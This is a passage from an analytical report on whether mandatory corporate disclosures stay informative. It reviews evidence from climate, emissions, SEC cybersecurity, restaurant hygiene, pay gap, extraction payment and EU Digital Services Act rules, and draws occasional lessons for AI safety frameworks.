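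The study covered 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, by companies in the MSCI World index of large listed companies in developed countries. In another blog post, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues report that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the decade, but non-specific ones increased by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Financial companies increased their commitments by more than 150%.

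This is better evidence of drift than the British figures on AI risk, because the study followed a fixed list of companies, with an average of more than nine reports from each. But the companies may have kept their old commitments unchanged and added vaguer ones as climate pledges became fashionable.

Bingler and colleagues then asked whether three voluntary initiatives were associated with less cheap talk. The initiatives were the TCFD, Climate Action 100+, through which large investors jointly press selected companies to act on climate change, and the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' emissions targets. The following estimates, from pre-publication slides by Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, show how much higher or lower the index was for companies in each initiative, after adjusting for country, industry, year and financial characteristics.

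| | 2010–2020 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the TCFD | +0.039 | +0.025 |
| Target of Climate Action 100+ | −0.036 | −0.041 |
| Has a science-based target | +0.001 | +0.001 |

TCFD supporters therefore had a vague share about four percentage points higher than similar companies. But the recommendations came out only in 2017, so the second column is the more natural test, and the difference in that column was smaller and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It seems safer to conclude only that supporting the TCFD did not make commitments more specific, and not that it made them vaguer.

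The result for Climate Action 100+ held in both periods. It fits the finding by Fung and colleagues that disclosure systems improve when their users are well organised, since these investors question companies directly and can vote against their directors. However, this is only an association. The investors chose which companies to press, and may have chosen ones with more concrete projects to describe. Likewise, companies with little to report may have endorsed the TCFD to improve their image.

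Companies with more cheap talk also tended to increase their emissions faster, but the slides show this only for 2017–2020, with no clear link across the whole decade. Companies that had received bad press over environmental incidents also had higher cheap-talk scores, as we'd expect if some of them use vague promises to repair their reputations.

Companies may also copy one another's climate reports. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, classified recent reports from 828 US-listed companies and found them strikingly similar in style across industries and company sizes, which they take as a sign of imitation. But they gave each report a few broad labels, such as "specific" if more than 40% of its relevant paragraphs were specific, and any large set of reports will look alike when sorted into so few categories. Choi and colleagues' work on Covid-19 disclosures is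 stronger evidence of copying because it followed the wording over time.

### When climate narratives became compulsory

Most of this evidence concerns voluntary reporting. Bingler and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a mandate might work better, pointing to France, where a law had required large financial institutions to report on climate risk since 2016. French companies disclosed much more than companies elsewhere, especially under the two neglected headings. This is encouraging, but it comes from only one country, and France may have differed in ways other than the law.

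New Zealand is a better test. It was the first country to require comprehensive climate reporting against a binding standard, which applies to financial years starting in 2023 or later. The standard follows the TCFD's structure and covers about 170 large listed companies, banks, insurers and fund managers.

In *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (2025), Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues used a language model to find the passages relevant to each requirement of the standard and judge whether the company had met it. They compared companies' scores with the trend before the mandate. Scores had been rising gradually, and both the scores and the number of reports jumped when the law took effect.

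The jump may understate the law's full effect, because some companies told the researchers they had started early to prepare for it. It may also overstate the effect, because climate reporting was growing worldwide and this test had no comparison group of companies outside the mandate. Many companies used first-year exemptions from the hardest requirements, particularly quantifying the financial effects of climate change.

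A follow-up study, *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework* (Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 700 disclosures. It measured how many requirements companies covered and how much detail they gave, and both improved. Metrics and targets again lagged behind the other headings, so the mandate reduced this weakness but did not eliminate it. The body that writes the standard paid for the evaluation, which is a reason for some caution, though some of the results were unfavourable. In a 2025 survey, many of the 48 respondents, especially investors, reported little demand for their disclosures.

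Gehricke and colleagues have so far found no link between better reports and lower emissions relative to company size. It may be too early to tell, because cutting emissions can take years of investment. The University of Auckland's *When climate reporting fails to create impact* (2024) describes another study that concluded that mandatory disclosure does not guarantee better behaviour.

Directors in New Zealand could face up to five years in prison for the worst breaches of its disclosure mandate, according to the Institute of Directors' *How does your board measure up to New Zealand's climate disclosure benchmark*. Edgar (2024), one of the institute's advisers, argued in *Legislation and liability* that this threat was hindering the transparency the law was meant to promote. The claim is plausible, given how liability affects American companies' risk-factor disclosures, but the institute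 represents the directors who face the penalties, and the measured quality of reports rose anyway.

Early results from Europe look worse. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) first applied to reports on 2024. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), in *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, calculated the cheap-talk index for the EURO STOXX 50, a group of fifty large eurozone companies. The median rose from 0.550 in 2020–2023 to 0.592 in 2024. The typical report also became less upbeat in 2024, going from about three sentences on climate opportunities for every two on climate risks to roughly equal numbers.

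Bax and colleagues had only one year of data under the directive and no comparison group, so something other than the directive may have caused the change. A higher index also doesn't mean that readers learned less. A company with 100 commitments and a score of 0.550 has 55 vague commitments and 45 specific ones. If its score rises to 0.592 and it now makes about 110 commitments, it still has about 45 specific ones. The reports contained more climate text than before, so many companies may have increased the number of specific commitments while increasing the number of vague ones by more.

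This could also explain why New Zealand's mandate looks successful and the EU's does not. The New Zealand study gave companies credit for covering what the law required but did not penalize them for adding generic text. A longer report might contain more facts but make them harder for readers to find.

### What happened when companies had to publish emissions

The studies of emissions figures instead measure whether companies emitted less after they had to publish those figures. If they did, someone presumably learned something from the figures.

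Since 2013 Britain has required listed companies incorporated there to state their total Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018:

effect of the rule = change in British companies' emissions − change in other companies' emissions

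Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a Europe-wide recession. On this measure, British companies cut their Scope 1 emissions by about 8%. Their emissions also fell by 10% relative to sales, so they did not simply produce less. Their profit margins did not change significantly.

Unusually, the emissions data came from the EU's carbon trading system rather than from the disclosures under study. Large industrial sites had to report verified emissions under that system both before and after 2013, so the British companies could not have produced the fall by changing how they counted. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a reduction of about 16% from the same law. Downar and colleagues note that the 2019 study relied on voluntary disclosures and outside estimates, so their own lower figure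 is probably more reliable.

The trading system also makes the result surprising, because anyone could already have looked up each site's emissions and added them up. The law only required companies to publish the total where investors would see it. Apparently, most of the people who would use a piece of information can remain unaware of it for years after it becomes public.

The estimate is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because the dataset includes only 24 British companies, mostly manufacturers. Anything else that affected British companies alone after 2013 could have contributed to the estimated effect, including other environmental reporting introduced by the same law. Some companies may have cut their Scope 1 emissions by shutting down their own generators and buying electricity instead, or by moving production outside Europe, which the data do not cover.

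The United States instead required individual industrial sites to report their emissions. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) studied this programme, which covered over 6,200 sites and about half of US emissions in 2010. Sites began measuring that year, but the Environmental Protection Agency did not publish the data until January 2012. Tomar compared them with Canadian sites because those had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. After publication, American sites cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones.

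Sites began measuring their emissions before the data were published, so Tomar could check whether measurement alone reduced them. He found no significant fall while sites were reporting only to the EPA. This suggests that measuring emissions isn't enough to reduce them, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because he had to estimate what sites had emitted before 2010.

Tomar thinks sites used the data to compare themselves with their competitors. The spread of emissions within industries fell 20–31% after publication. Sites that looked worse than their peers later made larger cuts, but only when he ranked them using figures that were already public. If dirty sites had been about to improve anyway, newer, unpublished figures should have predicted the cuts too. Companies that often looked up their competitors' financial filings also reduced emissions more.

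He found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public. The cuts were larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests companies were worried about future laws. Downar and colleagues instead suspect the British companies feared embarrassment in front of investors and customers, but they did not test this directly.

These results don't prove that numbers are better than prose, since nobody has measured both kinds of disclosure by the same standard. Emissions are also unusually easy to compare, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every factory and engineers largely agree on how to measure it. AI developers have no such unit for dangerous capabilities. If several of them had to publish results from the same test, a developer might notice that its safeguards were weaker than a competitor's and improve them, much as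 the American factories seem to have done. This inference from factories depends on the test measuring something that matters.

### Where the rules stand

In June 2023, the ISSB published international standards that build on the TCFD's recommendations, but the standards bind companies only where a government adopts them. Britain has required TCFD-style reports from its largest companies since 2022. Elsewhere, regulators and courts have cut back or delayed several of the most ambitious rules.

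| Rule | What it asks for | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| SEC guidance (2010) | Climate risks that general rules, such as the one on risk factors, already cover | It clarified existing duties and created no new ones |
| SEC climate rule (March 2024) | Narrative on material climate risks, and emissions from some larger companies | The SEC paused it in April 2024 and stopped defending it in court in March 2025 |
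| US emissions reporting programme | Emissions from large industrial sites | The EPA proposed in September 2025 to end most of it |
| EU CSRD | Detailed narrative and figures | In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million |
| California's emissions law (SB 253) | Emissions from companies with revenue above $1 billion | The state regulator planned to collect the first reports in August 2026 |
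| California's climate-risk law (SB 261) | TCFD-style narrative from companies with revenue above $500 million | A federal appeals court blocked it in November 2025 while it considered a challenge |

By exempting smaller companies from the CSRD, the EU will complicate later research on it. If those companies write more generic reports, the average report will become more specific even if the remaining companies don't change theirs.

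## What have the cybersecurity disclosure rules produced?

Since December 2023, listed companies in the United States have had to report serious cyberattacks within days and describe their defences once a year. The attack reports are few and often lack detail, but they usually contain news for investors. The annual descriptions cover topics that companies had hardly written about before, yet researchers have found no sign that investors react to them. Before the rule, the SEC relied on guidance, which led companies to publish many more warnings about cyberattacks but made each warning a weaker sign of danger.

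### The years of guidance

In 2011, no SEC rule mentioned cybersecurity, but the agency's staff pointed out in published guidance that existing rules, including the one on risk factors, could require a company to disclose cyber risks and attacks. In 2018, the commissioners issued guidance that reinforced this and added advice about internal policies and about insider trading between an attack and its announcement.

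*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) summarises the research on what followed the 2011 guidance. Gao and colleagues (2020) found that cyber risk disclosures became more common and longer between 2007 and 2018, with a noticeable increase after 2011. Li, No and Wang (2018) found that the few companies that disclosed cyber risks before 2011 usually faced a real threat, and that their disclosures predicted later attacks. After the guidance, disclosures became common and predicted attacks less well.

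This can happen without any company's text getting worse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies face a 20% chance of an attack and the other 900 face a 2% chance. If only the 100 riskier companies warn investors, a company with a warning is ten times as likely to suffer an attack as one without. If 700 of the safer companies add a warning too, the chance among companies with a warning falls to 4.25%, only about twice the chance among the rest. Readers then need details to tell the riskier companies from the safer ones.

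Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, looked for such details in the 10-Ks of 61 companies that suffered ransomware attacks between 2018 and 2021. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They sorted 7,681 statements about cybersecurity into four groups: future risks, measures to reduce risk, responses to an attack, and damage from an attack.

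The statements about future risks were mostly vague. In a typical one, the company warned that a significant breach "could result in a materially adverse effect on our operations". Only 18% of companies mentioned ransomware as a risk before they suffered an attack, compared with 59% afterwards, although ransomware was also becoming more prominent in those years.

Companies wrote more informatively about attacks that had happened. The insurer CNA Financial, for example, disclosed that ransomware had disrupted its network in March 2021 and that the intruders had copied personal information about staff and some policyholders. But only 55% of companies described their response in the report for the year of the attack, and only 14 of the 61 quantified the damage.

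Some companies may not have known how much an attack had cost them. Nine of the 16 that mentioned insurance when describing the damage gave an amount, compared with five of the other 45. Adams and Moore think that making a claim helps a company find out the cost. Similarly, companies often had no facts to report in their modern slavery statements because they had not looked for any.

### What the 2023 rule requires

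Disclosures remained inconsistent under the earlier guidance. When the SEC (2023) adopted its rule, it explained that companies varied in how specifically they described an attack's cause, scope and impact. Some also mixed cyber risks with unrelated ones, which made the cyber risks hard to find.

| | Item 1.05 of Form 8-K | Item 106 of Regulation S-K |
|---|---|---|
| When a company reports | Within four business days of deciding that an incident is material | Every year, in the 10-K |
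| What it must describe | The material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact | Its processes, if any, for assessing, identifying and managing material cyber risks; whether those risks have affected it materially or are likely to; the board's oversight; management's role |
| What the SEC proposed but dropped | Whether the incident is continuing, whether anyone took or altered data, and whether the company has fixed the problem | Whether any director has cybersecurity expertise |

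A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. If it lacks some of the required information when it files, it must amend the report later. The US Attorney General can postpone a report that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

### The security objection

Businesses told the SEC that the detailed disclosures it proposed would help attackers. If a company announced an attack in progress, the intruders would learn that the company had noticed them. If it revealed an unrepaired weakness, other criminals might exploit it, perhaps at every company with the same supplier.

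The SEC accepted this argument as a reason to withhold details of an attack, but not as a reason to delay reporting it. It dropped the questions about stolen data and repairs, and made the incident report mainly about the effect on the business. It also let companies leave out technical information if disclosing it would hinder their response. But it refused to let them wait until they had contained an attack, because investors would be trading in the meantime without knowing about it.

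This seems a reasonable place to draw the line. An attacker could use the name of a company's security software or a list of its untested systems. The date of a past attack, its cost and the number of customers affected are much less useful to an attacker, and investors want this kind of detail. There are exceptions. For example, a company that reveals how much its insurance covers may be telling criminals how large a ransom to demand.

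Companies are probably vague to reduce their legal risk as well as to protect their security. Haapamäki and Sihvonen treated legal language in a company's 10-K as a sign of litigation risk, and found that companies with more of it wrote shorter and less specific descriptions of their defences. Either motive would lead a company to write less, so it is hard to know how much detail security alone would justify leaving out.

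AI developers could make a similar objection to publishing details of their safeguards. If the analogy with cybersecurity holds, that would be a good reason to withhold instructions for getting around a safeguard, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that the safeguard failed a test. In AI, though, it may be harder to disclose the failure without also revealing how to get around the safeguard.

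### How companies have reported attacks

A listed company files Form 8-K, a short report, when something important happens between its regular reports. It can also use the form to announce a cyberattack voluntarily under Item 8.01, which covers any other event it thinks investors should know about.

*An Update on the SEC's Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2024) reviewed the filings of the first six companies to report under Item 1.05 and found that they described the incidents at a high level, with little detail beyond what the rule required. Some companies filed under the item before they knew whether an attack was material. Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* describes filings that reported no material impact on operations but left open whether there would be a material impact on the company's finances.

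Gerding (2024), who headed the SEC division that reviews company filings, tried to stop this in May 2024 by encouraging companies to use a different item, such as 8.01, for attacks that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed. He argued that investors might otherwise be unsure what a report under Item 1.05, headed "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", meant. The law firm Debevoise (2025) explains that a company that later finds such an attack material must then file under Item 1.05. If an attack is obviously material but its full effects are unknown, the company should file at once and add the effects later.

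Many companies took Gerding's advice. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) reports that 26 companies had used Item 1.05 by 11 February 2025, while 28 had used Item 8.01 since his statement. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 15 companies under Item 1.05 and 26 under Item 8.01 from April 2024.

*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) counts cyberattack filings more broadly, using software that identifies them from their text, whatever their item number. Of 309 such filings from before and after the rule, only 48 used Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect, about two-thirds have appeared under other items, mostly 8.01, so an investor who looked only at Item 1.05 would miss most of the attacks that companies announce.

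If companies follow Gerding's advice, the move to Item 8.01 at least lets investors tell from the choice of item alone whether a company considers an attack material. But Item 8.01 has no required contents, so a company that uses it can say as little as it likes about the impact.

Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies filed far fewer reports in the first year than the growth of cyberattacks had suggested, and that those reports gave only the bare minimum of detail. Greenberg Traurig is more positive and says recent reports describe the affected systems and data in more detail than the earliest ones did. If that is right, these disclosures have improved over time instead of drifting toward boilerplate.

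It is unclear how many companies have reported a material impact. Greenberg Traurig says that amended reports typically conclude there was none. A company may still have been right to file if it had good reason to expect a material impact at the time. The SEC also counts harm to reputation or customer relationships, which may be hard to measure.

Disclosure depends on each company's own judgement of what is material, and companies hit by ransomware have applied the word loosely. Of the 61 victims, 19 called the damage immaterial and only one called it material. Among the 14 that gave figures, the median loss was $17.9 million for those that called the damage immaterial and $44.5 million for the rest. With so few companies, the difference could easily be chance.

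Even so, the reports contain facts. The data company edgar.tools examined 71 filings and found that 38% confirmed data theft and 68% reported business disruption. In the five trading days after a report, share prices fell in 41 of 61 cases, and the median change was a loss of 2.4%. About half of all shares fall in an ordinary week, so this is some evidence that the reports were news to investors, though it comes from a vendor's own analysis.

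Academic research supports the same conclusion. Gordon and colleagues (2024), cited by Haapamäki and Sihvonen, found that share prices fell further when companies disclosed a breach in an 8-K than when the news came out in other ways, and then recovered more strongly. Companies may choose the 8-K for their worst breaches, which could explain the larger fall, but investors still learned something from the announcement.

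### How companies describe their defences

Item 106 added a new section to the 10-K, Item 1C. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of these sections from 2024, the first full year. They trained software to sort sentences about cybersecurity by topic and compared Item 1C with the risk factors to check whether companies had merely moved old text into the new section.

| Share of sentences about cybersecurity, 2024 | Risk factors | New section |
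|---|---|---|
| Possible harm from attacks | 76% | 13% |
| Processes for managing risk | 16% | 43% |
| Board oversight | 1% | 20% |
| Management's role | 1% | 13% |

The median company kept its 26 sentences about cybersecurity in the risk factors and wrote 29 more for the new section. The rule therefore produced text on new topics. Adams and Moore found the same change among ransomware victims, where the median number of statements about reducing risk was 1 without the new section and 19 with it.

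New topics do not guarantee informative text. The new sections averaged 0.05 for specificity, about the same as the risk factors that Hope and colleagues studied. Haapamäki and Sihvonen also had a language model summarise each section, and calculated how much shorter the summary was:

bloat = (words in the section − words in the summary) ÷ words in the section

The average bloat score was 0.59, so a typical section of 710 words shrank to about 290 when summarized. The score is lower than the 0.79 an earlier study found for managers' discussion of the year's results. But a summary can drop useful details along with padding, so a high score doesn't prove that the lost words were boilerplate. Larger companies scored higher on both bloat and specificity, apparently because they wrote more of everything.

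The study found that companies tended to write longer, more specific sections when their closest competitors did. Some of this may be imitation, but companies in the same business may also have similar defences. The study did not measure how much wording companies shared.

Under the mandate, companies that had suffered an attack wrote no more about their defences, and were no more specific, than companies that had not. Under the earlier guidance, past attacks had been among the best predictors of how much a company disclosed. Haapamäki and Sihvonen think the mandate set a minimum that every company now meets, so victims no longer have a special reason to write more.

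They also looked for a market reaction in 1,204 filings. Neither share prices nor trading volume responded to the length, bloat or specificity of the new section, and analysts showed little interest in it. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 percentage points of price movement per standard deviation of specificity, nearly four times the effect Hope and colleagues found for risk factors.

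The section may still have value inside companies. Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed four people from the cybersecurity industry and corporate finance. The interviewees said companies wrote mainly to comply, but thought the rule had led companies to document their arrangements properly and had made boards more accountable. Four interviews are too few to establish these benefits, and a market test would not detect them.

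### Events and processes compared

A short incident report can be informative. If a company writes only that intruders entered its billing system on 3 May, investors learn something new and specific to that company, and customers who could not pay their bills that day can confirm it. By contrast, "our audit committee oversees cybersecurity risk" is true of many companies and may stay true for years.

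The weakness of event reports is that readers can't tell why a company hasn't filed one. It may have had no attacks that year, judged an attack immaterial, or failed to notice one. The annual descriptions at least cover every company, including those that have never detected an attack.

Each kind of disclosure can make the other more useful. Haapamäki and Sihvonen describe a study by Chen and colleagues (2023) of 10-Ks that companies filed after a breach. Share prices fell when companies failed to expand their cyber risk disclosures, but not when they expanded them as expected. Knowing about the breach seems to have given investors a reason to read the standing text and a standard to judge it by.

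The two parts of the rule differ in timing and subject as well as form, which limits the comparison. Investors might also care about an attack but not about governance, however well a company described it. Still, an AI safety framework mostly describes standing processes, so the record of Item 106 is probably a better guide to it than the record of Item 1.05. A framework might be more informative if it included dated facts, such as when the developer last ran a test and what it found. This is an inference, since nobody has tried it under the cybersecurity rule.

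### Warnings about attacks that had already happened

A company's warning that hackers could gain access to its systems is true but misleads investors if hackers already have. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies over their disclosures about the same hacking campaign, which had reached them through SolarWinds software.

| Company | Fine | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
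| Unisys | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | It mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It knew of the intrusion but described its risks in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It left out what kind of code the hackers had taken and how many encrypted credentials they had reached |

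The Check Point case comes closest to a fine for boilerplate. The SEC faulted the company for continuing to use general language after it had something specific to disclose. But the companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court decided whether the SEC was right. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, warning that companies would respond by filling their risk factors with immaterial incidents.

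The SEC had less success when a company contested its claims. In October 2023 it had sued SolarWinds itself and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC argued, among other things, that SolarWinds's risk factors were too generic and that the company should have updated them as warning signs accumulated. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found that the risk factors had described the dangers clearly enough, and noted that a very precise warning could help attackers.

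He did let the SEC pursue its claims about a security statement on SolarWinds' website. The statement described strong password rules and tight control over who could use the company's systems, and the SEC said internal records contradicted it. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so these claims never went to trial.

The ruling fits the pattern in Cazier and colleagues' study, in which judges treated vague warnings more leniently than specific ones. The court dismissed the claims about general risk factors but let the case proceed over the concrete statements about passwords. But the SEC alleged that those statements were false. It would have had no grounds to sue over equally specific statements that matched the company's records.

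Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* advises companies to introduce their risk factors as management's opinions about the future, not factual claims about past events. Adding this introduction is easier than rewriting the warnings and may help in court, but it gives investors no new information about whether an attack has occurred.

### The rule in late 2026

Both parts of the rule appear to remain in force, but banking groups want the SEC to rescind them. In May 2025 five banking and financial associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. LexBlog reports that one of their complaints was that public reports conflict with the confidential ones companies make to other agencies. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) describes a letter of 10 April 2026 in which the associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 106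 as well.

The SEC has shown some sympathy for cutting back disclosure requirements. It withdrew proposed rules that would have made investment advisers report significant cyber incidents, according to the news site CyberScoop. KMK Law's *Securities Snapshot* (2026) reports that Uyeda has suggested streamlining the descriptions that Item 106 requires.

*A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) lists no proposal to change the cybersecurity rule as of 1 September 2026, although the SEC had proposed in May to rescind its climate rules entirely. SEC staff also planned wider amendments to company disclosure requirements, which could eventually change Item 106.

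On the evidence so far, investors would lose more if Item 1.05 were repealed than if Item 106 were shortened. Without Item 1.05, companies could still announce attacks voluntarily, as many now do under Item 8.01, but they would no longer have to report the most serious ones by a deadline or include specific information.

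## Do required details and common templates keep disclosures informative?

The SEC wanted companies to be specific about both cyberattacks and their defences, but its rule produced more new information about attacks than about defences. Requiring particular details seems to matter more than telling companies to avoid boilerplate. Required numbers have the best record of keeping disclosures informative, at least where someone outside the company can check them. Common templates make companies easier to compare and mistakes easier to find, but they don't prevent careless or evasive answers.

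### Five ways to require specificity

"Be specific" can mean several things. The table shows what each might require of the invented company that buys its valves from Norvik.

| Requirement | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| A fact | Name every supplier that provides more than half of an important part |
| A number with a set method | State its largest valve supplier's share of last year's spending on valves |
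| Fixed fields | Enter the supplier, part, share and location in the same four boxes as every other company |
| An account of changes | Say what has changed since last year's report, and why |
| Machine-readable filing in one place | Upload the answers as a data file to a public website that holds every company's |

A rule can include some of these without the others. Canada's forced-labour questionnaire sets the questions, for example, but a company can still answer them vaguely. Stock phrases are harder to use when a rule requires a number, though the number may still be wrong or irrelevant.

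None of the regimes below tests a requirement to report changes, so the evidence for it is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that investors overlooked revealing changes in 10-Ks. Investors might notice more of these changes if companies had to list them, but companies might also learn to write "no material changes" every year.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without making them show diners the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows. Inspectors started from 100 points and deducted a fixed number for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. A restaurant needed 90 points for an A, 80 for a B and 70 for a C.

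Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by an average of 4.4 points. In cities that had not yet made display compulsory, they rose by 3.3 points. This may be a sign of unravelling, but those restaurants may also have expected display to become compulsory.

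Higher scores could mean that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors were more lenient. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for illnesses usually caught from food. Admissions fell by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, so Jin and Leslie concluded that hygiene had improved. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited this result.

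The result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used data from many more years and found that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently from contaminated eggs, had struck Southern California shortly before grading began. Illness was already falling across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

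Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy in those years. They found an apparent effect there as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they used those counties as the comparison group for Los Angeles, the effect of the grades disappeared.

In a reply in the same journal, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the benefit would have to be about as large in places without grades as in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant.

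Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for revenue and scores, so diners probably did use the grades. But without the hospital result, we can't tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

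The scores also depended heavily on the scoring method. In July 1997, before the grade cards were introduced, the county stopped letting inspectors deduct points for their overall impression of a restaurant. That change presumably didn't make kitchens cleaner, but it raised the average score by 8 points, nearly twice the estimated effect of the cards.

### Pay gaps and payments to governments

Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the percentage gap between men's and women's hourly pay, the gap in their bonuses, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. The government prescribes the calculations and collects the results on one website. In an earlier survey of 855 employers, only a third had ever calculated their pay gap and just 3% had published it, so the rule produced information that even many of the companies didn't have.

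*Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) compared companies slightly above the 250-employee threshold with companies slightly below it. The rule reduced the gender gap in hourly pay by 19%, or about 50 pence from a starting gap of £2.60. The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, not because women's grew faster.

The published figures don't show this effect. The average company's median pay gap was 12% in the first year and stayed between 12% and 13% afterwards. That average can stay flat despite the effect because it covers employers of all sizes above the threshold and also depends on which jobs men and women do. Publishing a number can therefore change a company's behaviour even if the number is a poor measure of that change.

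Publishing the pay gaps may have helped. Companies with larger gaps did worse in surveys of their reputation, and companies that had spent more on advertising, which are more exposed to public opinion, seem to have narrowed their gaps most. A similar Austrian law, under which employers gave pay data only to their staff, had no detectable effect. But a Danish law that also kept the data inside companies did narrow the gap, so publication may not be essential.

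Rules for oil, gas and mining companies provide a test of whether requiring more detail keeps disclosures informative. Between 2014 and 2017, European countries and Canada began to require such companies based there to publish what they paid foreign governments for each project. Campaigners wanted this detail because a country-wide total can hide a suspiciously low payment for one mine.

*The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures* (Rauter, 2020) used the host countries' own records to compare these companies with competitors that did not have to disclose. The disclosing companies' payments rose by about 12%. The increase was larger among companies that campaigners had targeted or the press often covered, so fear of embarrassment probably played a part. The campaign group Global Witness had published a handbook on finding low payments in the data and trained journalists to use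 it.

The rule also had drawbacks. Disclosing companies cut new investment by 28% relative to their competitors and won fewer drilling licences in Africa. Some licences passed to companies the rule didn't cover, whose wells were slightly less productive. Rauter attributes this to the rule's uneven coverage, not to disclosure itself.

His data do not show whether project-level detail was necessary, because the records from before the rule contain only totals for each company and country. Regulators disagree about whether it is. When the SEC adopted its own version of the rule in 2020, it let companies combine payments, and one commissioner, Lee (2020), objected that this would obscure information crucial to fighting corruption.

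Someone other than the company could check most of these numbers. County inspectors produced the hygiene scores, and host governments knew what they had received. But British employers calculated their own pay gaps, and in the first two years some entered the bonus gap as a sum of money instead of the required percentage.

### Risk assessments by large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children and fundamental rights. It must also reduce those risks and publish a report. Of the regimes considered so far, the DSA is probably the closest to AI safety frameworks, because it requires companies to identify serious dangers from their own technology, judge how bad they are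 and explain their safeguards.

The Digital Services Act lists the kinds of risk that reports must cover but prescribes no metrics or format. The first reports appeared in November 2024, and Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, noted that their redactions and formats had already raised questions. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that these first reports gave too little information about the data, metrics and methods behind the platforms' judgements.

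The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) gives examples. YouTube acknowledged that its design might encourage addictive behaviour in children and listed countermeasures, such as reminders to take a break, but did not explain how it had evaluated these measures. X warned that heavy use of social media might increase the risk of depression and self-harm, but the safeguard it named was a ban on posts that encourage suicide or self-harm, which does little about heavy use.

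In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed the assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from the 2023 to 2025 rounds. It found that later reports were better organised and easier to read but not meaningfully better in content, even though each ran to more than 100 pages. TikTok, for instance, rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining why. X sorted its risks into three tiers but did not disclose the thresholds between them.

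Arning describes a similar comparison by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy. The two groups judged the first two published sets of reports against four benchmarks drawn from the law, including whether readers could assess the platforms' safeguards. They found no meaningful progress between the two sets in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

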